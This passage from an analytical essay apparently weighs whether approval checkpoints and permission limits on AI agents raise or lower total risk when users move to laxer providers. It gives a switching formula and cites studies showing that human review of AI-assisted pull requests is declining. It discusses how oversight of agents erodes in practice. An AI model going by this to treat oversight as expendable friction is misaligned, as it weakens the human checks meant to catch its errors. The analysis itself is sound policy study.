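The nearest hint about *d* comes from METR (2026). Significantly more developers than before declined to join its study because they didn't want to do some of their work without AI. That suggests people will avoid a large loss of convenience, but METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, and losing AI altogether is a much bigger sacrifice than waiting for permission. A provider could measure *d* directly by giving a random half of its new customers the stricter settings and comparing how many in each half left. It would still have to find out where they went, since people who stop using agents altogether add no risk.

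### Checks that apply to every provider

A bank's cap on every payer applies whichever agent the customer uses, so it lowers both *rl* and *rg* in the formula. If it brings *rl* down to *r0* or below, no amount of switching to laxer providers can make the checkpoint backfire.

This works only if resource owners refuse some requests, and software projects provide a test. Whoever controls a project decides which pull requests to merge, whichever agent wrote them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests written by people with AI help received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributions from people with little ownership of the code were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Some of these changes may have been trivial, but an owner who cared about outside risk would probably check newcomers more closely.

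*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this share held steady. For those with signs of AI use, the rate was typically about 8 points lower, though weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. The share fell most among "fleet operators", a group with heavy signs of automation. People reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of their pull requests, down from about half in early 2024.

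Automated review replaced some of the missing human review. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, and the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. The flat reversal rate is some reassurance about ordinary bugs, but it doesn't rule out security flaws that nobody has noticed.

Checks by the resource owner are a strong answer to the shift to laxer providers when the owner bears the loss and can automate the refusal. A bank, for example, loses money or customers when it lets a fraudulent payment through, and its payment limit works automatically. The checks are weaker when the owner also gains from the agent's speed, as when a software team wants a new feature and its reviewers are short of time. Owners also compete, so a shop that blocks agents may lose sales to one that admits them.

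### Narrow checkpoints and trust

Supporters of the checkpoint can also keep *d* small by checking very little. Few of Progent's permission updates needed approval, and GitHub's autonomous agent needed a person only at the end of its task. The firm's invoice agent could pay every ordinary bill under its cap without stopping.

The number of interruptions is an imperfect measure of how much they delay work, however, since a single approval can hold up a day's work. It is better to set a limit that software can apply, and to save human approval for permissions that a few people need rarely. But those people are the heavy users in the earlier example, and a narrow checkpoint puts its whole burden on them. A provider that wants to keep them has to offer a quick decision and a safe way to do the work, such as access to one server for an hour. A flat refusal is more likely to send them to another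 provider.

Trust might bring in customers who would otherwise have chosen the laxer provider. If the strict provider gains a share *g* of its original number of users this way, the condition becomes

*d* < (*r0* − *rg*) / (*rl* − *rg*) + *g*

Each percentage point of customers gained therefore offsets one point lost. In the starting case, a provider that gained 10 per cent could lose up to 47.5 per cent before total risk rose.

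There is little evidence that *g* is large. Companies have a reason to pay for safety because a leaked customer list harms them, but most organisations in the survey that Zorz reports had already given up some human approvals. Anthropic presents itself as safety-focused, yet it judged that a unilateral promise to pause would hurt it too much. Customers notice every delay a checkpoint causes but can't see the accidents it prevents. Certificates, or lower insurance premiums for agents with enforced limits, could make the benefit visible before anything goes wrong.
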